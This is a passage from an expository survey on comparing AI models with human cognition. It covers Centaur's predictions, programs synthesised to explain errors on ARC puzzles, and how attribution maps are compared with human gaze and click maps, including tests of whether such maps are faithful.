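Binz and colleagues report two results that go beyond choices, the first of which concerns response times. People tend to take longer when they are less certain which option to pick, so Binz and colleagues used the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions to estimate how long people took. Their statistical model accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 77% when they used the cognitive models' uncertainty. Da Pelo and colleagues object that this uncertainty is calculated from the same probabilities that Centaur learned to match to people's choices. The result is therefore mostly another sign that Centaur predicts choices well, and it doesn't show how long Centaur itself needs for a problem.

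Binz and colleagues also used Centaur's internal activity to predict brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. Centaur's activity gave better predictions than Llama's at every layer. For people reading sentences, Centaur's extra training improved the correlation by only 0.007. Orr and colleagues think the brain and Centaur both simply reflect the structure of the task, which would produce a correlation whatever algorithm each uses.

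Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show how easily such correlations arise. They asked ordinary language models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions, and the levels correlated with real scans at 0.86 to 0.93. However, the prompt included an example brain pattern, which the models may have largely copied. The two studies also measure different things, so these figures can't be compared with Centaur's peak correlation of about 0.37.

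### From a prediction to a readable rule

The Centaur paper's conclusion says that turning the model into a theory is the next step, and the paper includes a case study of how that might work. This is more cautious than *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, an announcement from Helmholtz Munich, the institute behind Centaur. The announcement's title makes the model's resemblance to human thinking sound settled.

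In the case study, participants chose between two products, each with a positive or negative rating from four experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering), to explain the choices. It suggested, among other things, that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Written as a formula, this strategy fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study. Centaur fitted better still, scoring 72.5 against the formula's 181.7 on a measure that penalises extra parameters (lower is better).

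Binz and colleagues then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula got wrong. In all of these, people had picked the product that had fewer positive ratings but was backed by a more reliable expert. So they replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two heuristics (counting ratings and following the best expert). The new formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

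Here the researchers used Centaur to estimate how predictable the choices were, and the estimate showed that their first formula had missed something. The explanation itself came from the readable formula. This is a sensible use of a model nobody fully understands, and it doesn't depend on Centaur working like a person.

The case study also shows that a good fit doesn't identify a single procedure, since a network with 70 billion parameters and a one-line formula fit people's choices equally well. Even the formula may not settle what people do. Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two heuristics instead of adding up weighted ratings. In their formulas, counting gives the four experts weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1, while following the best expert gives them 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If the combination averages the two scores equally, the weights become 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, so the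 result is itself a weighted sum. The weighted-sum strategy they rejected used different weights. A person who blends the two heuristics would make the same choices as one who adds up ratings with these averaged weights, so the two are only weakly equivalent.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a system in which a language model writes cognitive models as readable code, without extra training on human data. These models predicted people's behavior as well as Centaur or better, so opaque networks have no clear advantage in prediction, at least on the tasks where GeCCo was tested.

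### Writing a program for each wrong answer

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) also look for readable code, but for individual answers. They use puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The solver isn't given a list of options, so an answer can be wrong in very many ways.

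In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the odd one out, which becomes red. The most common wrong answer has the rightmost shape in red instead. LeGris and colleagues look for a program that would produce this answer as follows:

1. They start with a reference program that solves the puzzle correctly, written in a small language with 160 operations. People had written these programs for half of the puzzles, and a language model wrote most of the others.
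2. They give a language model the puzzle, the reference program and the wrong answer, and ask it to rewrite a few lines so that the program produces that answer. It gets 15 attempts, five each with a limit of two, four and eight lines.
3. Software removes any lines that no longer affect the result, runs the edited program on the test grid and discards it unless the output matches the wrong answer. In grids of ten or more cells, up to two cells may differ, to allow for slips of the mouse.

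A program that picks the rightmost shape rather than the least common one passes the check for this answer. It also gives the right result for the puzzle's first two examples, but not the third, so a person could plausibly have settled on it.

LeGris and colleagues applied the method to 6,261 different wrong grids made by people, after removing blank grids, copies and near misses. They also applied it to 4,166 wrong grids from two open reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, running the second at three levels of effort. The programs reproduced 49.1% of people's wrong attempts, or 42.7% if every cell has to match. For the models, the share ranged from 51.5% to 62.8%. The remaining errors may follow no rule, or a rule too far from the reference program. The method is also likely to miss rules more elaborate than the correct one, because it replaces lines and can't add them.

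Programs inferred from people's wrong answers tended to be simpler than the correct rule. Where people had written the reference program, the error programs were 19.1% shorter on average. Part of this difference comes from the method, which can remove lines but never make a program longer. As a control, LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure on correct answers, and those programs were 5.2% shorter. They conclude that people often settle for a simpler rule.

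The control may not be strict enough to support that conclusion. Few lines can be removed from a program that must still produce the correct answer, but almost any way of breaking a program can make some of its lines unnecessary. Programs for arbitrary wrong grids might therefore also be shorter than the control, and comparing against them would show how much of the shortening is specific to people.

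Most of the programs also don't fit the examples people were shown. About 21% of the reproduced attempts correspond to programs that work for some of the examples, and 1.7% to programs that work for all and are arguably just as valid as the intended rule. The other 77% correspond to programs that work for none. It would be strange to infer a rule that contradicts every example on the screen, so some of these people may have applied a better rule badly, or the program may not be the rule they used.

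### Comparing people's errors with models' errors

LeGris and colleagues could compare human and model errors directly because the same method describes both in the same language. They trained classifiers to distinguish the two, using only how often each program calls each operation compared with the reference program. The classifier score below is the probability that the classifier correctly identifies the model's error when given one human error and one model error on the same puzzle. Guessing would score 0.5.

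| System | Accuracy | Shortening beyond the control | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 13.9 points | |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 14.7 points | 0.58–0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 15.3 points | 0.57–0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 21.1 points | 0.68–0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 24.5 points | 0.74–0.77 |

With all the models pooled, the classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.69. They reliably identified the errors of the two less accurate set-ups, but their scores were not reliably above chance for the two that were more accurate than people. More accurate models make fewer errors, so the classifiers for those two set-ups had only 197 and 236 model errors to train on, against 714 and 991 for the others. The result therefore doesn't establish that better models make more human-like errors. A count of operations is also a crude description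 of a program.

The most common type of error for both people and models was to use the right operation with the wrong feature, such as colouring the rightmost shape instead of the rarest. This error accounted for 45% of people's reproduced attempts. Some of this similarity could come from the method, since language models from one family proposed all the edits and sorted the errors into types.

The differences are easier to trust because the method would tend to hide them. Added arithmetic appeared in 10–16% of models' error programs and about 5% of people's. People were more likely to leave out a single drawing or colouring step, at about 12% against 2–9% for models. People and models also differed in which puzzles they tended to get wrong. People's success rates correlated with a model's at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' rates correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. These correlations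 don't depend on the synthesised programs.

### Several programs for one answer

When the method could reproduce an error, it typically found two different programs that did so, and sometimes as many as twelve. In one puzzle, the solver has to expand single cells into 3 × 3 squares of a new colour. Suppose an answer is correct except that the centre of each square keeps its old colour. One program produces this error by applying the right step to too few cells, colouring only the empty ones around the centre. Another draws a ring around each cell but leaves out the step that fills in the middle.

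To measure how serious this problem is, LeGris and colleagues generated 148 wrong answers from known programs. When allowed three edits, the method found a matching program for all but one answer, but it recovered the original program only 62–65% of the time. The recovery rate for human errors is probably lower, because the programs for those errors needed nearly three edits on average, while most of the test errors came from changing a single line.

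Writing the rule as code therefore makes it clear but doesn't show that it is right. Oude Maatman argues more generally, in *Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it*, that formal models can't fix psychology's theories while the data still fit so many of them.

With a better-chosen puzzle, one more answer from the same person could sometimes rule out one of the programs. If two coloured cells were side by side, the program that colours only empty cells would leave both alone, while the program that draws rings would paint over each with the other's ring. The extra answer would also test a prediction, which the current method doesn't do because it is given each wrong answer before it writes the program. Centaur at least has to predict choices it hasn't been given.

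Even the right program would leave out part of the procedure because, as LeGris and colleagues say, their programs describe the rule a person may have applied and not how the person found it. One hint about the search comes from the puzzles with human-written reference programs. Of the attempts there that were matched by partly successful rules, 41% had a rule that fit the first example or examples but not the later ones, and only 17% had a rule that fit just the last. This may be because people check the examples in order and stop early, or because the puzzles' designers put the simplest examples first. To find out which, LeGris and colleagues suggest recording what people say while they work, how long they take and where they look.

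## Comparing attribution maps with human judgements

Recording where people look is one way to find out which parts of a problem they use. An attribution map estimates which pixels or words a model uses. If the human record has the same format, a researcher can calculate how well the two match. This measures only whether people and the model use the same parts of the input. A dermatologist and a network could both rely on the edge of a mole, the dermatologist for its shape and the network for its colour.

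### How a gradient map works

An image classifier turns a picture into a score for each category, such as "melanoma". The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which one of those scores would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. A gradient attribution map shows this rate for every pixel.

A toy classifier might score three-pixel pictures as a × b + 2c, where a, b and c are the brightnesses of the pixels. In a picture with a = 5, b = 1 and c = 3, brightening the first pixel slightly raises the score by 1 times the increase in brightness, the second by 5 times and the third by 2 times. These multipliers are the gradients, so the map marks the second pixel as the most important. In a picture with a = 1, b = 5 and the same c, it would mark the first.

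The gradient map shows how much the score would change if each pixel changed, which is slightly different from how much each pixel contributed. In the first picture, the third pixel contributes 6 of the 11 points, although its gradient is only 2.

A real network has too many pixels and weights for anyone to do this by hand, but backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, gives all the gradients in a single backward pass. Researchers usually ignore the sign of each gradient and combine the three colour channels into one number per pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients this way to highlight the areas of a picture that matter for a given category. Other methods hide parts of the picture and record how the output changes, or use the activity in a late layer of the network, which gives a coarser map.

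### How researchers collect human importance maps

Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) built a two-player game called Clicktionary for *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* The teacher sees a picture, while the student sees a blank screen and has to name the object. As the teacher drags the mouse over the picture, small squares of it appear on the student's screen. Once the teacher starts, squares keep appearing until the student gets the answer, and each has to be close to the one before. Teams score better if they need fewer squares, so teachers have a reason to begin with the most useful part. The human importance map is the average number of squares that teachers placed over each pixel.

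Clicktionary needs two people at once, which limited it to a few hundred pictures. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, replaced the student with a neural network and called the new game ClickMe. The player has seven seconds to reveal enough of the picture for the network to recognise it. In total, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 pictures, or about 2.4 maps per picture. Players favoured the faces of animals, even snakes, and the fronts of vehicles.

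A ClickMe player might learn what helps the network instead of what would help a person. The network also failed to recognise the object in 47% of rounds, and the researchers kept the maps from those rounds. But for pictures that appeared in both games, the ClickMe maps correlated strongly with those from Clicktionary, where a person had to recognise the object.

Linsley and colleagues also tested whether the clicked parts help people recognise pictures. They showed 120 people partly hidden pictures and gave them about half a second to decide whether each contained an animal. One group saw the parts marked in the ClickMe maps and reached its best accuracy with only 6% of the pixels visible. A second group saw the parts that attract attention when people look at a picture with no task in mind, and needed the whole picture to reach its best accuracy. The clicked regions therefore contain information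 that people can use, although this doesn't prove that people rely on the same regions when they see the whole picture.

Clicks record what a person thinks would help somebody else recognise the object, while eye tracking records where a person looked. As Müller, Thoß and colleagues explain in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, eye tracking doesn't require people to know what information they need, but their eyes also drift to the centre of a picture and to eye-catching things unrelated to the task. Eye tracking also doesn't capture what people take in through peripheral vision.

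Researchers can instead ask people to outline or rank the parts of an image that matter. This measures what people say is important, and they can be wrong. Müller and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which participants ranked 50 segments of a scene by their relevance for classifying it. The participants put the main object first. Other people then recognised the scenes from fewer segments when the order came from a network's attribution map rather than from the participants, because the map's top segments included more of the surroundings.

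The easiest human maps to obtain are the boxes or outlines that already come with a dataset. These mark where an object is, so they don't show how anyone recognised it. A box around a dog includes its tail and some of the carpet, even if everyone identifies the dog by its face. For text, annotators highlight the words or sentences that support a judgement, such as the part of a beer review that describes the smell.

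### Scoring the overlap

When people judge by eye whether two maps match, their answer depends on how the maps are drawn. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) found in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* that people judged the fit between a map and an object differently depending on whether the map was drawn as a heatmap, contour lines or a solid mask. People were also more willing to accept a map that was too large for the object than one that was too small.

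Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, use three scores instead. Suppose a picture has 16 cells. People mark four of them, the model's map covers six, and three cells are in both:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | both | model | |
| 2 | both | people | model | |
| 3 | | | model | |
| 4 | | | | |

- **Intersection over union** is the number of cells in both maps divided by the number in at least one. Here it is 3/7, or 0.43.
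- **Coverage of the human region** is the share of the people's cells that the model's map includes, which is 3/4, or 0.75.
- **Share of the map inside the human region** is 3/6, or 0.50.

A map that covered the whole picture would score 1 for coverage, but only 4/16 = 0.25 on the other two measures. A map of one correct cell would lie entirely inside the human region but cover only a quarter of it. Intersection over union is low for both maps, so it is the strictest of the three. It is also below 1 whenever the map and the human region differ in size, so a six-cell map can score at most 4/6 = 0.67 against a four-cell region.

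Some overlap could also occur by chance. Six cells placed at random would cover, on average, 1.5 of the four cells that people marked, so an overlap of three is twice what chance predicts. If people had marked most of the picture, a random map would score well.

An attribution map gives every pixel a number, so all three scores require the researcher to choose a cut-off above which pixels count as important. In some tests, Boggust and colleagues kept the pixels more than one standard deviation above the map's average. If the three shared cells in the example also had the map's highest values, a stricter cut-off could leave only those three, which would raise intersection over union from 0.43 to 0.75 without any change to the model or its map.

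Rank correlation avoids the cut-off. It orders all the pixels from most to least important in each map and measures how similar the two orders are. With no ties, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose people rank four cells 1, 2, 3, 4 and the model ranks the same cells 2, 1, 3, 4. The rank differences are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their squares sum to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and opposite orders give −1.

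Researchers often use a measure of human agreement as a rough noise ceiling and divide the model's correlation with the human map by it. If human agreement is 0.66 and the model's correlation is 0.25, the model scores 0.25 / 0.66, or 38%. To measure split-half agreement, researchers randomly divide the participants into two groups, average the maps within each group, correlate the two averages and repeat this many times. Split-half agreement was 0.88 and 0.79 in the two Clicktionary experiments.

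A model that captured exactly what all the players had in common could score above 100%, because each half-group's average is noisier than the full group's average. The percentage therefore isn't a strict share of the highest possible score.

### Sorting decisions into types

An average score can hide different kinds of mismatch. Shared Interest therefore sorts cases into eight types, using the overlap scores and whether the model's answer was right. The examples in the table come from an image classifier that Boggust and colleagues tested.

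| How the map fits the human region | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | Human aligned: a trailer truck, recognised from nearly all of the truck | Confuser: a picture labelled "moped", classified as a motor scooter |
| Inside the region, but covers little of it | Sufficient subset: a tractor, recognised from its tyre | Insufficient subset: a shopping cart holding two whippets, classified as a whippet |
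| Covers the region and much else | Context dependent: a streetcar, recognised from the car and the tracks | Context confusion: a trailer truck beside a field, classified as a harvester |
| Little overlap | Sufficient context: a snowmobile, recognised from a helmet | Distractor: a moped near a church, classified as a church |

Several of the mistakes look reasonable. For example, the picture of the moped also contained a church, and the dataset allowed only one label. The snowmobile case is more worrying because the model reached the correct answer through a shortcut.

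The skin-cancer model that the dermatologist rejected had many cases of this kind, where it called lesions harmless because of artefacts that appeared only in the dataset's harmless pictures. But he was interested in the pictures where the map covered the lesion and some of the skin around it. Cancer cells can extend past the visible border, and he wondered whether the model had picked up changes too subtle for doctors to see. The "human" map in this test was only the outline of the lesion, so a map that differed from it could still be consistent with good medical reasoning.

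The same scores work for text. Boggust and colleagues used reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, in which annotators had marked the sentences about each aspect of the beer, such as its aroma or appearance. Neural networks predicted the reviewer's rating of each aspect on a scale from 0 to 1. One attribution method searched for a small set of words that would keep the model's confidence in its prediction at 85% or more.

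A researcher who had helped to develop that method went through the results for appearance. In most reviews, nearly all the words it picked were inside the marked sentences, which is consistent with human-like reasoning. However, the word "beautiful" alone was sometimes enough for a correct prediction, and the researcher thought such general praise shouldn't be enough to tell a beer's appearance from its other qualities. In an example about aroma, the model relied on "vague" and "odor" and predicted 0.3, while the reviewer had given 0.6. The same sentence also mentioned "caramel malt" and "noble hops".

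Whole-sentence annotations make some scores hard to interpret. If people mark a 20-word sentence and the model uses four of its words, the model's entire map is inside the human region, but coverage and intersection over union are both only 0.2. Much of the shortfall may come from words like "the" and "of" that no reader relied on either. The researcher also found reviews with incomplete or wrong human annotations.

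### Rating a whole model

*Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, 2024) rates a whole model by averaging the scores over a dataset. It uses intersection over union and the Pointing Game, which is the share of pictures in which the model's most important pixel falls inside the human region.

One experiment used handwritten digits with a coloured square in the corner. One network learned from pictures in which the square's colour indicated the digit, and another from pictures with random colours. On test pictures where the colour matched the digit, the first network was 99.6% accurate and the second 98.1%. But the most important pixel fell on the digit in only 4.8% of cases for the first network, compared with 69.9% for the second. On test pictures with random colours, the first network's accuracy dropped to 46.1%, which confirmed that it had relied on the square.

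This test is favourable because the shortcut was in a different place from the digit. A network that recognised apples only by their redness would still get a good score, since the red pixels are on the apple.

A second experiment shows how much the results depend on the choice of human region. Bang and colleagues trained three networks in the same way to tell whether a person was smiling.

| Network | Accuracy | Most important pixel on the mouth | On the nose |
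|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% |
| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% |

If the mouth is taken as the region people use, A looks human-like and B doesn't. But a smile also changes the cheeks and eyes, and people can recognise it without seeing the mouth. A fair test would require knowing which of these cues people use, and nobody had measured that here.

A model's score also depends heavily on the attribution method. Across 195 image classifiers, intersection over union ranged from 0 to 0.2 with gradient maps. With Grad-CAM, which produces coarser maps, it ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 across the 150 of those models it works with. Bang and colleagues note that gradient maps of vision transformers often show rectangular blocks, because these models cut the picture into patches before processing it. They conclude that a transformer's score isn't directly comparable with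 a convolutional network's.

### Accuracy and alignment

The first Clicktionary comparison used a single network, VGG16. When Linsley and colleagues made its maps with a method that divides the final score among the pixels, the maps had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the human ones. The correlation was 0.03 when they used a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how the output responds to changes in each pixel. Both figures were far below the agreement among players, but they would give quite different estimates of how much the network's maps overlap with the human ones.

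Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, extended the comparison to 84 networks. They made a gradient map for each picture, calculated its rank correlation with the average ClickMe map and divided the result by the players' split-half agreement of 0.66. The best network, DenseNet121, reached 38% of the players' agreement, a raw correlation of about 0.25.

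Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment got worse as accuracy improved. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, had an alignment score of 22%, the same as BagNet33, which classified only 63% of the pictures correctly. The human maps concentrated on parts of objects, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, while the networks' maps included more of the background.

As a control, Fel and colleagues also averaged all the human maps into one, which mostly marks the centre, and compared it with each picture's own human map. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than this control. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so a score that looks like partial agreement with people may reflect little more than that habit.

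The same decline appeared with the Clicktionary maps and in an experiment that didn't use the networks' attribution maps. Fel and colleagues revealed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that Clicktionary players had found important, asked 199 people and the networks whether the picture contained an animal, and compared how quickly accuracy rose as more of the picture appeared. The more accurate networks tended to be less like people. The experiment is useful because its result can't be a side effect of the gradient method, although it still depends on the human maps to decide what to reveal.

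In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) returned to the question with networks from a large public library. As the networks' accuracy increased, their alignment with the ClickMe maps first rose, then fell. The best-aligned network was an adversarially robust version of ResNet50, which accounted for about 50% of the variation in the human maps. The paper reports a similar rise and fall in how well networks predict recordings from monkeys' brains.

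The studies agree that the most accurate classifiers are not the most aligned, but they differ in several ways:

| | Fel and colleagues | Linsley, Feng and Serre |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 84, from several sources | Hundreds, from one library |
| Attribution map | Plain gradients | Smoothed gradients |
| Accuracy test | ImageNet with one correct label per picture | ImageNet with several correct labels allowed |
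| Best network | DenseNet121 | Adversarially trained ResNet50 |
| Best score | 38% of human agreement | About 50% of the variation in human maps |

The two best scores aren't on the same scale. Accounting for 50% of the variation normally means a correlation of about 0.7, almost three times DenseNet121's raw figure. Fel and colleagues also included networks trained for robustness, and none scored above 38%. The smoothing or the scoring therefore probably explains part of the difference, so it isn't good evidence of progress between 2022 and 2025.

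Müller and colleagues point out that a network may match people poorly because it uses unsuitable parts of the picture, because the attribution map is wrong about which parts it used, or because people are mistaken about which parts matter. All of these could contribute to the decline. Fel and colleagues think that accurate networks may rely on shortcuts in ImageNet, such as backgrounds that often appear with certain objects. They also consider whether the networks have become better than people at the task, but are cautious because many of ImageNet's labels are wrong.

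The maps could also be part of the cause. The newer and more accurate classifiers include many transformers, whose gradient maps have the block pattern that Bang and colleagues describe. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, but it also begins by cutting the picture into patches, so its low score may partly have the same cause. The decline in the experiment with partly hidden pictures suggests that the maps aren't the whole explanation.

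### Vision-language models

Those results come from models that only classify pictures. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues studied models that describe pictures in words in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026). They tracked the eyes of 49 people looking at 200 photographs. Some of the people described the whole scene, while others said what a person in the picture was paying attention to.

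Christian and colleagues used the models' attention weights instead of gradients. As a vision-language model writes each word, it combines information from different patches of the picture, and the attention weights set how much each patch counts. They averaged these weights over all the words in the description and calculated the rank correlation with each participant's gaze. The average correlation between the gazes of two people doing the same task was only 0.272 when describing someone's attention and 0.248 when describing the scene. These figures serve as the human ceiling.

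People tend to look at the centre of a picture, so the researchers also calculated a partial correlation that controls for a map of people's average gaze on the other 199 pictures. The table gives each score as a percentage of the ceiling, which the researchers recalculated for the partial correlations.

| Map | Person's attention | Corrected for centre | Whole scene | Corrected for centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
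| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 78% | 94% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 54% | 66% | 32% |
| Small captioning model | 89% | 68% | 89% | 54% |
| Average gaze on other pictures | 74% | −2% | 94% | −3% |
| Outlines of the people in the picture | 98% | 92% | 80% | 72% |

For descriptions of the whole scene, Molmo's attribution maps matched human gaze no better than the average gaze map, which contained no information about the picture. After the correction for centre bias, however, Molmo kept most of its score, while the average map lost all of it. Qwen's match depended much more on the centre than Molmo's did. In the other task, marking every person in the picture predicted a viewer's gaze almost as well as another viewer's gaze did.

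Molmo's results are much closer to the human ceiling than those of the older classifiers, but this doesn't show that newer models are more human-like. The ceiling here is the agreement between two individuals, which is easier to reach than agreement between two group averages. There were also many maps to choose from, because each of Molmo's 784 attention heads has its own set of weights. Christian and colleagues used the head that best matched human gaze, and checked the choice on pictures they hadn't used to make it. The result shows that some part of Molmo tracks where people look, but not that this part has much influence on what the model writes.

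The small captioning model shows a weakness of rank correlation. People's gaze was concentrated on the equivalent of about 18 to 26 of the picture's 196 patches, while this model spread its attention almost evenly over 195. It still reached 89% of the ceiling, because rank correlation depends only on the order of the patches and not on how much more attention one gets than another. Blurring also raised the scores of all four models that the researchers had trained themselves, by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points. Smoothness may therefore have raised the scores of some networks in the earlier studies too, regardless of what those networks relied on.

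*HumanVQA* includes a preliminary comparison of model attribution maps with human gaze. The researchers hid random parts of each picture 400 times and recorded which hidden areas made the model do worse, a method that doesn't use gradients or attention weights. In their examples, the maps of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-11B, which write out an answer, were concentrated on the area the question was about, like the gaze of people who had read the question before seeing the picture. The maps of CLIP and SigLIP, which match pictures with captions, were more spread out, like the gaze of people who had seen the picture first. Each human map averaged only three to five people, so the examples are mainly illustrative.

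Other researchers prompt the model to produce a map. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) instructed models either to search a picture for something or to view it freely, and compared the points they output with the gaze of people doing each task. For the open model Qwen, the combination of the model's task and the people's task accounted for about 48% of the variation in the match, by a standard measure of effect size. In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026), maps that GPT-4o produced on request had an average correlation of 0.515 with human gaze.

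This approach works for models whose internal activity is not public, but GPT-4o's map was a prediction of where people would look, not a record of which parts of the picture the model used. A model can correctly predict that people will look at a face without using the face when it answers a question about the picture.

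## Whether attribution maps show what the model used

Like GPT-4o's, an ordinary attribution map can match human judgement without showing what the model used. Suppose the skin-cancer network that relied on surgical ink calls a harmless mole melanoma. A dermatologist would find a map that highlights the mole more convincing than one that highlights the ink, even though the network used the ink.

An explanation is plausible if it looks right to people, and faithful if it reflects what the model actually computed. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argued in 2020 that researchers should evaluate the two separately, because people can't tell by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) adds that researchers often use attribution to find a model's flaws, which are usually cases where the model doesn't behave like a person. Preferring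 the method with the most human-looking maps could therefore hide those flaws.

*AI-Generated Images* (2026) deliberately compares maps from software that detects AI-generated pictures with areas that people marked, and chooses the attribution method that matches best. Its stated aim is plausibility, and it takes the methods' faithfulness as already established. This is a reasonable way to pick an explanation for people to read, but it would be circular to then use the chosen method to test whether the detector relies on the same areas as people. Faithfulness is also much less settled than the paper assumes.

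### Integrated gradients

A gradient map can miss pixels that the model used, even when the model is simple. Suppose the output is f = min(1, x1 + x2), the sum of two pixel values capped at 1. If both pixels are 1, a slight change to either leaves the output at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, and the map marks neither pixel, although setting both to 0 would lower the output to 0.

Integrated gradients is a method that avoids this. It starts from a baseline, often a black picture, changes it gradually into the real one and averages each pixel's gradient along the way:

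score for a pixel = (its value − its baseline value) × its average gradient along the way

On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each gradient is 1 until both pixels reach 0.5, and 0 after that. The average gradient is 0.5 and each pixel has changed by 1, so each scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1, which is how much the output rose from the baseline. This property is called completeness.

The scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline were (0, 1), the sum would already be at the cap, and both pixels would score zero. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero because it matches the baseline, so the method can't assign importance to the blackest part of a mole.

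Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised integrated gradients, also required that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* describes this requirement, called implementation invariance. It makes sense for explaining outputs, but a method that meets it can't distinguish weakly equivalent systems. For example, it would give identical maps to Rule A from the transplant case and its subtracting version.

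Equally accurate networks can have quite different attribution maps. In *Signal or noise?*, researchers trained networks on the same heart recordings from different random starting points. All were accurate, but their maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The paper suggests that the networks had learned different, equally valid representations. If so, each map could correctly show what its own network used without showing which part of a heartbeat matters in general.

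The same problem affects models that predict human judgments. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained several networks to predict how authentic people would find a picture. The attribution maps were usually stable when they retrained a network of the same design, but they conclude that the networks' good predictions didn't show which cues people use. They call such maps "weak evidence for cognitive mechanism".

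### Randomisation tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, working back from the output. After each step, they compared the new map of the same picture with the original map. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so its map should look very different. They also compared maps from normally trained networks with maps from networks trained on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise.

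Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these tests. Guided backpropagation, which lets only positive signals through on the backward pass, gave similar maps even when the network's higher layers were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no training.

An edge map could still get a good score against human maps, because people mark objects, which have edges. The tests can rule out such methods, but a method that passes them can still produce unfaithful maps. Plain gradients pass, yet they give zero to both pixels in the capped sum.

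### What the impossibility results rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sums of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs.

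Two models with one input each show how this can happen. Suppose the baseline input is 0 and the actual input is 1. Between them, model F's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while model G's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, then falls back to 1. Both outputs are 1 higher at the actual input than at the baseline, so a complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both models. But lowering the input slightly from 1 would lower F's output and raise G's, so the score alone isn't enough to tell which way a model's output would move.

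The argument applies only to models that can be nonlinear between the baseline and the input, as neural networks can. If the model had to be linear, the score would answer the question. The argument also applies only to questions about the model's behaviour near the input. If the question is about the total change from the baseline, a score of 1 is correct for both models.

Plain gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and they show how very small changes to the input affect the output. In the example, the gradient at 1 is 1 for F and −2 for G. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Winkler and colleagues did essentially this, without relying on an attribution map, when they photographed the same moles with and without ink.

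### Deletion tests

A deletion test checks an attribution map by replacing the pixels it ranks highest, for example with black or grey, and recording how far the model's accuracy or confidence falls. A steep fall suggests that those pixels mattered. An insertion test starts with a blank picture and adds the highest-ranked pixels first.

A picture with a grey hole is unlike anything in most training sets, so the model may be reacting to the hole rather than to the missing pixels. Balasubramanian (2023), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, calls this missingness bias. The shape of the hole can also reveal the answer, since a bird-shaped hole still looks like a bird. Balasubramanian's remedy is to mask the network's internal activity as well, so that the network processes only the visible part. Another remedy is to retrain the network on masked pictures, but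 the retrained network may not use the same pixels as the original.

These problems can produce strange rankings. In one test in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), where the network sees only the pixels that a map selects, integrated gradients scored 28.1% and a random map scored 43.9%. Pixels scattered at random may leave a grainy but recognisable version of the whole picture, so it would be odd to conclude that random maps are more faithful.

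A faithful map can also mark pixels that seem irrelevant. Suppose a mole's brightness in a photograph depends on its pigment and the lighting, while the brightness of the skin beside it depends only on the lighting. A good model could subtract the skin's brightness from the mole's. The gradients would be 1 for the mole and −1 for the skin, so the map would show both as equally important, although the skin's brightness alone contains no information about the pigment.

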